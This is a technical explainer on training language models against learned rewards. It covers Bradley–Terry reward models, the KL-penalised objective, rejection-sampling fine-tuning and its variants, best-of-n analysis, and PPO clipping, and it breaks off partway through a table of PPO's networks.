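# Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, PPO and GRPO: training language models against learned rewards

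## Language models, learned rewards and the objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training a language model to write text that people prefer. People choose among several texts, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The developers then train the language model to write text that the reward model scores highly.

Three procedures for that last step appear often in the literature. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws several texts for each prompt, keeps those with the best scores and trains the model to imitate them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises or lowers the probability of each piece of a text in small, capped steps, based on how the text's score compares with the prediction of another network. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) omits that network and compares the scores of several texts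 for the same prompt. All three can also use rewards from a program that checks answers, so a result about any of them is hard to interpret without knowing where the reward came from.

Later work on training language models against learned rewards built on two OpenAI papers, both of which used PPO. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used 5,000 human comparisons to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style. People preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only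 learned to imitate human summaries.

### Probability, token by token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words; GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. A sampling routine draws one, appends it and repeats until it draws an end marker. The resulting text is a completion, $y$. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a policy, so the language model being trained is also called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights.

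The probability of a whole completion is the product of its token probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 make a completion with probability 0.09. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Supervised fine-tuning works directly on this quantity. Somebody supplies prompts with good completions, and the optimiser adjusts $\theta$ to minimise

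$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $D$ is the set of examples. This is the same next-token loss that produced the model in the first place, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, except that the tokens of the prompt do not count towards it. The model learns to write answers and not to predict questions.

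The loss can only raise the probability of the supplied text. Stiennon and colleagues list three problems with this. The loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, because both are departures from the example. It also gives poor examples as much weight as good ones. Finally, the model in use continues its own text, including its mistakes, although in training it continued only text written by others. A score for finished completions partly addresses all three problems, provided that someone can supply it.

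### Reward models and verifiers

People find it hard to put a number on a text. Ziegler and colleagues report that in early experiments their labellers could not give consistent fine-grained marks, while comparisons proved almost as useful in tests on synthetic tasks. The usual way from comparisons to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each completion has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of one beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

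$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

To build a reward model, developers take a language model and add a small output layer that yields a single number for a prompt and completion together. They then fit it to the recorded choices. If people chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the loss for that pair is

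$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

As a running example, suppose a prompt has only four possible answers, A, B, C and D, and the reward model gives them the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. The predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is then $\sigma(1)$, about 73%, and the chance that a person prefers A to D is $\sigma(3)$, about 95%. If a labeller chooses A over B, the loss is 0.31; if the labeller chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and the fitting step narrows the gap between the two scores. Pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin barely change it.

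Adding 10 to all four scores would change none of these predictions, so comparisons don't determine the zero point, and developers set it by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts and used the four-way version of the formula. They rescaled their scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's output.

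The scores also reflect the labellers' disagreements. In the summary project, two researchers looking at the same pair of summaries agreed 73% of the time, and labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. A reward model's score is therefore an estimate of noisy human preferences, and the gap between the score and true quality can widen once the language model is trained to raise the score.

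Such a reward model gives a single score to a finished completion. A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning, so its training data must label every step, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect. An outcome reward model outputs, after each token, a probability that the final answer will be right. It differs from a process reward model mainly in its training labels, because every token in a completion gets the same label, right or wrong, according to the final answer. Lambert notes that the literature uses the term "outcome reward model" loosely.

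A verifier is a program that compares a final answer with a known solution, or runs code against tests, and returns a reward by a fixed rule, for instance 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Unlike a reward model, it is not fitted to judgements. (Some older papers on mathematics problems use "verifier" for a trained network.) In *Lecture 3* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert points out that the training algorithms stay the same when a verifier replaces the reward model. The risks change, because a verifier has no fitted errors for training to amplify. However, a verifier that checks only the final answer gives the full reward to a correct answer reached by bad reasoning.

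### The objective and its optimum

Training on the score alone would send the policy wherever the score is highest, including to strange text on which nobody ever tested the reward model. The standard objective therefore charges for distance from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

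The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on text that is unlikely under the reference model. It is an average over the policy's completions, so a trainer can estimate it by sampling completions and averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign to them. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

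Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps completions close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In Ziegler and colleagues' story task, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labellers judged only style. The second reason is weaker when a verifier replaces the reward model, and according to Lambert many such training runs use a smaller penalty or none.

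Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model. For some experiments, they set a target distance and adjusted $\beta$ by at most 2% per update, raising it when the policy was too far from the reference model and lowering it when the policy was too close.

The policy that maximises $J$ has an exact formula. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof, which starts by putting the score inside the logarithm:

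$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{w(x,y)}\right], \qquad w(x,y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The denominator $w$ is positive but does not sum to 1 over all completions. Let $Z(x)$ be its sum, and divide by it to obtain a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\right)$$

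The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions are identical, so $\pi = \pi^*$ is the unique maximizer. *EXACT* (2026) reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and uses the objective's strict concavity to show that the maximizer is unique.

The formula predates its use in language model training. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory, where Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) arrived at it independently, and through Ziebart's (2010) work on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

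Now give the four answers reference probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so that the best answer is the rarest and the mean score is 0. With $\beta = 1$:

| Answer | Reference probability | Score | Probability × exp(score) | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.4 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Sum | 1 | | 1.73 | 1 |

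The mean score rises from 0 to 1.08 at a KL divergence of 0.54, and the objective reaches log 1.73, or about 0.55. A policy that always answered A would have a mean score of 2 but a KL divergence of log 10, about 2.3, so its objective would be −0.3, which is worse than with no training. A smaller $\beta$ penalizes drift less, so the optimum gives A a probability of 0.75 at $\beta = 0.5$ but only 0.12 at $\beta = 10$.

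If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the optimum does too, whatever the answer's score, so the optimum only reweights answers the reference model could already write. The formula depends on the scores and $\beta$ only through the ratio $r/\beta$, so doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$. Values of $\beta$ from two projects are not comparable unless their scores have the same scale.

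The optimum is easy to calculate when there are only four possible answers. For real text, the calculation is impractical because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible completion. The story continuations of Ziegler and colleagues were only 24 tokens long, but GPT-2's vocabulary allows more than $10^{112}$ completions of that length. Training therefore has to approach the optimum through samples.

### The policy gradient and the baseline

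A sampling method needs to know how a small change in $\theta$ alters the expected score. The difficulty is that $\theta$ does not appear in the score. It appears in the probabilities of the completions, and one cannot sample from the derivative of a probability. The way round is the identity $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which is the chain rule for the logarithm:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

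The right-hand side is an average, so we can estimate it by sampling completions, multiplying each one's score by the gradient of its log-probability, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and taking the mean. The expression is called the policy gradient, and REINFORCE is the simplest algorithm that uses it. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same log-probability gradient but gives every example a weight of 1 instead of a score, which can be negative.

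Raw scores make noisy weights. If all of them are positive, every sampled completion gets a push upwards, bad ones included, and only the average over many samples sorts good from bad. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(x)$, usually an estimate of the expected score for that prompt. The subtraction costs nothing on average, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = b(x)\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

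The probabilities of all possible completions sum to 1 whatever the network's weights, so when the weights change, the changes in probability cancel. This argument holds only if $b$ is independent of the completion whose score it adjusts. The difference $r(x,y) - b(x)$ estimates the advantage, which is how much better this completion did than expected.

In the four-answer example, suppose the policy has one adjustable number (a logit) per answer, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of these numbers. At the reference probabilities, the expected gradient is 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B, 0 for C and −0.4 for D. The values for A and B are equal because A's higher score exactly offsets its being sampled half as often. Adding 10 to every score, a change that could not be detected from any set of comparisons, leaves the expected gradient the same but raises the variance of a one-sample estimate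 of A's component from 0.29 to about 12.5. Subtracting the new mean score of 10 brings the variance back to 0.29.

The KL penalty fits into the same scheme. Trainers subtract it from the score of each sampled completion and use

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

as the reward. This $R$ itself depends on $\theta$, which ought to add a term to the gradient, but the extra term is a constant times the expectation of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ and vanishes for the same reason as the baseline. At the optimum $R$ equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ for every completion, about 0.55 for each of A, B, C and D. With that value as the baseline every advantage is zero, and the policy stops moving.

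## How rejection-sampling fine-tuning works

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning avoids the policy gradient. It uses the scores to choose training examples and leaves the rest to supervised fine-tuning:

1. Sample $n$ completions for each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score every completion with a reward model or a verifier.
3. Keep the best completion for each prompt, or every completion above a threshold.
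4. Fine-tune on the kept completions with the loss $L_{\text{SFT}}$.
5. Optionally, return to step 1 with the new policy.

Stopping after step 3 gives best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring completion to the user without changing the model's weights. Lambert describes the full loop as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference fine-tuning. Meta's Llama 2 is among the models trained with it.

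### The older procedure in statistics

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning takes its name from rejection sampling, a method for sampling from a distribution $q$ that is hard to sample directly. The method requires an easier distribution $p$ and a constant $M$ such that $q(y) \le M p(y)$ for every $y$. One draws $y$ from $p$ and accepts it with probability $q(y)/(M p(y))$, so that the accepted draws follow $q$ exactly.

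If $q$ is the optimum $\pi^*$ of the KL-penalised objective and $p$ is the reference model, the acceptance probability is $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. In the four-answer example with $\beta = 1$, the procedure accepts A every time, B 37% of the time, C 14% and D 5%. It rejects about three draws in four.

Unlike exact rejection sampling, keeping the highest-scoring of $n$ samples involves no target distribution, constant or random acceptance, and it uses only the order of the scores. Exact rejection sampling is possible with language models, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses it in a clinical experiment. But it can need a prohibitive number of draws for each accepted one, and for such cases the paper offers fine-tuning on a modified reward as an alternative.

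With a verifier, the two meanings of rejection sampling are nearly the same. If the target distribution is the policy restricted to correct completions, the acceptance probability is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so keeping every pass is rejection sampling in the statistician's sense. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about mathematical reasoning, where the reasoning usually determines the final answer.

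### The best-of-n distribution

Picking the best of $n$ completions amounts to sampling from a new distribution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write down exactly. Assume that no two completions have the same score. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that one draw from the reference model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner is $y$ when all $n$ draws score no higher than $y$ and at least one of them is $y$ itself, so

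$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

For the four answers and $n = 4$:

| Answer | Score | Reference probability | $F$ | $F^4$ | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | −1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| A | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.34 |

Best-of-4 has a mean score of 1.08 and a KL divergence from the reference model of 0.59. The optimum for $\beta = 1$ had the same mean score, to two decimals, at a slightly lower divergence of 0.54.

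In general the divergence is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. To see why, lay the completions along a line from 0 to 1 in order of score, giving each a segment as long as its reference probability. A draw from the reference model is then a random point on the line, and best-of-n takes $n$ random points and keeps the rightmost. The rightmost point lies below $v$ with probability $v^n$, so its density is $nv^{n-1}$, while a single random point has density 1. The divergence between the two densities is

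$$\int_0^1 nv^{n-1}\log\left(nv^{n-1}\right)dv = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 nv^{n-1}\log v\,dv = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The text reveals only the segment in which the point fell, and losing the exact position can only shrink the divergence. Hence the inequality.

For $n = 4$ the bound is 0.64. It is close to the true divergence when the $n$ draws rarely repeat a completion, as with long texts, but it can be far too high when a few answers hold most of the probability. In the example, the divergence cannot exceed 2.3, its value when the policy always answers A, yet at $n = 100$ the bound is already 3.6. Earlier papers, including one by Stiennon and colleagues, treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues disproved this and found the bound loose even at $n \approx 20$ for Google's Gemma 9B on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?". Published curves that use the formula can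 therefore overstate how far best-of-n drifts, but not understate it.

A threshold produces a different distribution. If a share $w$ of the reference model's completions passes, each kept completion's probability is its reference probability divided by $w$, and the divergence is $\log(1/w)$. Keeping answers A and B in the example means $w = 0.3$, a mean score of 1.33 and a divergence of 1.20. Best-of-9 has almost the same divergence and a mean score of 1.57. But the threshold needs 3.3 draws on average to find a completion that passes, while best-of-4 uses four draws to reach a mean score of 1.08. Beirami and colleagues also find that best-of-n raises the reward more for a given divergence, while sampling until a completion meets a threshold raises it more for a given amount of computation.

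The analysis so far describes the training data. The supervised loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of its examples, so a perfectly fitted model would match best-of-$n$. Under that assumption, a second round with $n = 4$ raises $F^4$ to the fourth power, which is equivalent to best-of-16 but uses only eight samples per prompt across the two rounds. In the example, the mean score rises to 1.81 and the divergence to 1.68. The basic loop has no term that pulls the policy back towards the reference model, so the number of rounds and the size of $n$ together determine how far the policy drifts.

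### Variants

The loop comes from expert iteration, which Anthony and colleagues introduced in 2017 for game-playing programs. In expert iteration, a slow tree search, called the expert, finds better moves than a fast network can find alone. The network learns to imitate those moves, and the improved network then becomes part of the next expert. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning of a language model replaces the tree search with sampling and filtering.

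Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to reasoning in *STaR*. They prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with a few worked examples, sampled one chain of reasoning per question at low temperature and kept it if the final answer was right. When the model got a question wrong, they put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and asked again. They then removed the hint from the training example, as if the model had found the reasoning unaided. They restarted each round from the original model to avoid overfitting.

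On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt and 60.0% after training on answers alone. STaR reached 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, hints raised the score only from 10.1% to 10.7%, and hinted solutions covered 0.5% of the training problems. Yao and colleagues are sceptical of hints because models in their preliminary tests often wrote wrong reasoning followed by the supplied answer.

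The abbreviation RFT comes from *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023). Its method uses no hints and collects many correct solutions per problem, favouring those whose equations differ in form or order. In one example, some solutions reach the answer 10 in two steps and others in one. The accepted solutions join the original human-written training set, and one round of sampling and fine-tuning is enough.

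*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) replaced the answer check with a learned reward model. Each round used 2,048 prompts, kept the top-scoring completion for each and continued training from the current weights instead of restarting. With 32 completions per prompt, the mean score of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 0.77 to 2.29, compared with 1.87 for the replies that people had preferred in the dataset. This shows that the loop raises the score it selects on, but does not establish that the replies got better, because the reward model agreed with people on only 75% of held-out comparisons. In a run with eight completions per prompt at temperature 1.0, the trained policy finished at 2.14, short of its target of 2.48, the average score of the starting model's best-of-8 completions.

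Sampling takes a lot of compute, so ReST, by Gulcehre and colleagues (2023), samples one large batch and fine-tunes on it several times, raising the score threshold each time. ReST-EM, by Singh and colleagues (2023), uses a pass-or-fail reward and restarts from the base model each round, as STaR does, but it samples many solutions per problem and gives no hints.

Developers also combine rejection-sampling fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a vision-language model for physical tasks that uses it between two reinforcement learning stages. The model from the first stage generates reasoning, which filters reduce to about a million examples. A clean earlier checkpoint is then trained on these examples and becomes the starting point for the second stage.

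Many recent papers use the name RFT for training on another model's filtered completions, which is distillation. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) defines RFT as training on samples from a teacher such as GPT-4. When Dong and colleagues trained the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on its own best completions, its mean score rose from −1.23 to 0.21, compared with 0.74 when they used completions from LLaMA. A gain from a teacher's samples is therefore poor evidence of what a model can learn from its own.

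### The expectation-maximisation reading

Expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables, alternates between estimating the hidden variables and refitting the model to that estimate. Yao and colleagues, building on Singh and colleagues, treat the chain of reasoning as the hidden variable and the correct answer as the observed variable.

With a pass-or-fail verifier $v(x,y)$, the derivation is short. The policy's pass rate on a prompt is $p_\theta(x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,v(x,y)$. For any distribution $Q$ over passing completions, Jensen's inequality gives

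$$\log p_\theta(x) \;\ge\; \sum_y Q(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{Q(y)}$$

with equality when $Q(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,v(x,y)/p_\theta(x)$. The expectation step sets $Q$ to this value, which is the current policy restricted to completions that pass. Sampling and throwing away the failures yields draws from exactly this distribution. The maximisation step holds $Q$ fixed and adjusts $\theta$ to raise the right-hand side. Only $\sum_y Q(y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ depends on $\theta$, and maximising it is supervised fine-tuning on the kept completions.

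If both steps were exact, the sum of the log pass rates over the training prompts could never fall from one round to the next. Real training uses finite samples and a limited number of gradient steps, so the guarantee is only approximate. It also does not cover prompts outside the training set or the quality of the reasoning in a completion that passes. Choosing the highest-scoring of $n$ completions under a reward model does not fit the derivation directly, because there is no fixed "passing" event to define $Q$.

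STaR departs from this derivation in two ways. It samples one near-deterministic completion per question, which approximates draws from $Q$ poorly. It also trains on reasoning that the model writes after seeing the answer, which has a different distribution from unaided reasoning that reaches the correct answer.

### Choices within the loop

The most basic choice is whether to select the best completions for each prompt or the best across all prompts. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four completions each. Taking the best per prompt keeps completions with rewards of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the five best overall keeps 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, which includes two completions for the third prompt and none for the fifth. Using a reward model trained on comparisons is another reason to select within each prompt. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of each prompt's scores,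 so a completion that scores 0.7 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than one that scores 0.6 on another.

Some projects combine ranking with a threshold. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2027), in *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs*, sampled several pieces of reasoning from a teacher model for each user history. They scored each by how much it raised a frozen model's log-probability of the item the user chose next, and kept the top one only if the change was positive. In their ablations, most of the gain came from the ranking and little from the rejections.

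Sampling more completions per prompt improves the selected completion, with diminishing returns. In RAFT, the final score was 2.18 with 8 completions, 2.25 with 16 and 2.33 with 32. Human judges compared the 32-completion and 8-completion models on 100 prompts. They preferred the 32-completion model on 40 prompts and the 8-completion model on 24, and called the rest ties. Lambert lists 10 to 30 or more completions per prompt and temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0 as common settings.

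Temperature (a sampling setting that makes less likely tokens more probable as it rises) had opposite effects in two of the projects. Dong and colleagues found that raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 lowered reward only slightly, from 2.20 to 2.14, and made the trained model's text more varied. Zelikman and colleagues found that 0.5 or 0.7 consistently produced worse models than their low setting, because more completions reached the right answer through bad reasoning. The different filters probably explain part of this. Dong and colleagues used a reward model, which scores the whole reply, whereas Zelikman and colleagues checked only the final answer, which a random guess gets right 20% of the time on a five-choice question.

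Easy prompts can crowd out hard ones in the training data. With eight samples per prompt, a prompt that the policy solves 90% of the time contributes about seven examples on average, while one that it solves 10% of the time contributes fewer than one. Capping the number of examples kept per prompt reduces this imbalance. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) keeps only the first passing sample out of eight, which here would reduce the ratio from 9:1 to less than 2:1. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) instead filters the prompts, keeping those with mixed results and a controlled share of those the model always solves, and excluding those it never solves.

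Yao and colleagues' method estimates each prompt's pass rate and gradient size, then divides a fixed sampling budget among the prompts to reduce noise in the overall gradient. With a verifier as the reward, it converged two to four times as fast as RAFT that gives every prompt the same budget. A related technique removes duplicate solutions to the same prompt so that one solution doesn't count several times.

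The last choice is how many rounds to run. RAFT needed 15 to 18 rounds to level off with 8 completions per prompt, and 10 to 12 rounds with 16 or 32. RAFT also tested subtracting a KL penalty from each score before ranking, to limit how far the policy drifts from its starting point. The strongest penalty reduced the drift but lowered the final score from 2.14 to 2.03, while fluency stayed about the same.

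A model may improve simply because it trained longer on text in the right format. Lambert recommends checking for this with a control run that trains on randomly chosen completions from the same pool. If training on completions selected by reward does not beat the control, the scores contained no useful information for those prompts.

### What the filter discards

Filtering often helps. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned the model GLM-4.6 on 1,181 of its own agent trajectories, which are records of a model's actions and their results. The average benchmark score was 0.205 without filtering and 0.421 with it. But filtering gives a crude training signal because it discards the losing completions, how much better the winner scored, and every prompt on which no completion succeeded.

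The discarded samples might have shown the policy what to avoid. V-STaR, as summarised in *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), uses them to train a second model to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, with reported gains of 4% to 17% in test accuracy on mathematics and code. Discarding them may also harm calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *EpiCaR* (2026) says this often happens when a model is trained on correct answers alone, as in STaR.

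Evidence that margins matter comes from image generation. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) filtered its samples with a learned scorer, keeping the 57% that scored at least 0.5 and weighting them equally. Weighting samples by their rewards instead did better on every benchmark reported, and on several the filtered version did no better than the starting model. Margins may not matter as much for text.

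On hard tasks, the largest loss of training data comes from prompts for which no sample succeeds. Without hints, STaR ended up using only 25% of the GSM8K training problems. In *Marathoner* (2026), a teacher model attempted 53,000 computer tasks through three different agent programs, and 40,820 trajectories passed all their tests. That is about a quarter of all attempts, if each program attempted every task once.

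Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, use part of such failures for training. A second language model, the critic, labels each step of a failed trajectory. Training then skips the loss on harmful steps but leaves them in the context, so the student model learns to recover from mistakes without learning to make them. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed trajectories from a teacher model and evaluated it on SWE-bench Verified, which uses tests to check whether a model has fixed real software faults.

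| Training data | Faults fixed |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.0% |
| Failed trajectories only | 28.5% |
| Successful and failed, unfiltered | 28.5% |
| Successful only (ordinary filtering) | 30.9% |
| Successful, plus failed with harmful steps masked | 32.2% |

Most of the improvement over the starting model came from training on the teacher's trajectories at all, even the failed ones. Ordinary filtering added 2.4 points to unfiltered training, and masking added another 1.3 (95% interval 0.4 to 2.3). The gain from masking is small, since two training runs with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average, but repeated runs on the failed trajectories alone support it. Masking added 1.1 points there too. With either ordinary filtering or masking, the model fixed 45.8% of faults in at least one of seven attempts.

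The critic's labels for the 5,000 failed trajectories cost $660 and were rough. On 444 hand-labelled steps, it flagged 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. When Slinko and colleagues also masked the flagged steps in the successful trajectories, the result fell to 29.4%, below the result from ordinary filtering.

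## How PPO works on a language model

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning learns only from the completions it keeps, while PPO learns from every completion it samples. PPO uses the policy gradient to determine which tokens to make more likely and which to make less likely. A practical drawback of the plain policy gradient is that each batch of samples can be used for only one update, because the formula averages over completions from the current policy, and after one update the stored completions come from the previous policy.

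Sampling long texts takes a lot of compute, so trainers want to make several updates from each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) report in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that doing this with the plain objective often damaged the policy. An earlier method, trust region policy optimisation, prevented such damage by capping the KL divergence between the old and new policies, but it needed a quadratic approximation of the cap and a special solver. PPO aims for the same protection with ordinary gradient steps.

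### The probability ratio and clipping

Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that sampled the batch. For each token, the probability ratio is

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

It starts at 1 and moves as training changes $\theta$. Multiplying each token's advantage $A_t$ by the ratio corrects for the outdated sampling, because

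$$\sum_{y_t}\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid\cdot)\,\rho_t A_t = \sum_{y_t}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid\cdot)\,A_t$$

At $\theta = \theta_{\text{old}}$, the gradient of $\rho_t A_t$ is the policy gradient term $A_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. As $\theta$ moves away from $\theta_{\text{old}}$, the ratio only partly corrects for the change in policy, because it reweights the choice of token $t$ but not the preceding tokens, which were sampled from the old policy. Maximizing $\rho_t A_t$ also doesn't keep the new policy close to the old one. If a token has probability 0.01 under the old policy and a positive advantage, $\rho_t A_t$ keeps rising until the new policy gives the token probability 1 and the ratio is 100.

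PPO therefore maximises a clipped version:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\right]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ or above $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer limit. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2, and there are four cases outside them:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Minimum | Effect of the gradient |
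|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers the ratio |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises the ratio |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

In the first row, the token was good and is already 1.5 times as likely as before. The minimum is the constant 1.2, whose gradient is zero, so the token no longer contributes to the weight update. In the second row, the token was bad but has become more likely, perhaps because it shares weights with other tokens that the training reinforced. The minimum is the unclipped term, whose gradient still pushes the probability down, whereas clipping without the minimum would have made the gradient zero and left the probability uncorrected.

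Clipping does not guarantee that a token's probability ratio stays within the clipping range. It stops the token's own gradient from pushing the ratio further once it passes the limit, but a single large step can overshoot the range, and gradients from other tokens can push the ratio out of it. On the first update from a batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect.

The customary $\epsilon = 0.2$ comes from experiments on simulated robots. Schulman and colleagues tested variants on seven robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$, 0.76 with 0.1 and 0.70 with 0.3. Without clipping it was −0.39, because on one task the trained policy did far worse than a random one. The best variant with a KL penalty between successive policies scored 0.74. The policies were networks with two layers of 64 units,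 much smaller than a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

That difference matters for clipping, according to Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*. A token with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012 before reaching the upper limit, whereas a token with probability 0.8 can rise to 0.96, a change 800 times as large. They instead limit the change in probability itself, so that rare and common tokens can change by the same amount. *VAPO* (2025), a modified PPO from ByteDance for long mathematical reasoning, still clips the ratio but widens the upper range to 0.28, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens rise further. It keeps the lower range at 0.2 because a wider one would let training push token probabilities towards zero and reduce the variety of what the policy can sample.

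### One training step and the four models

With a learned reward, PPO involves four networks:

| Model | Output | Changes during PPO? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A completion and its token probabilities | Yes |
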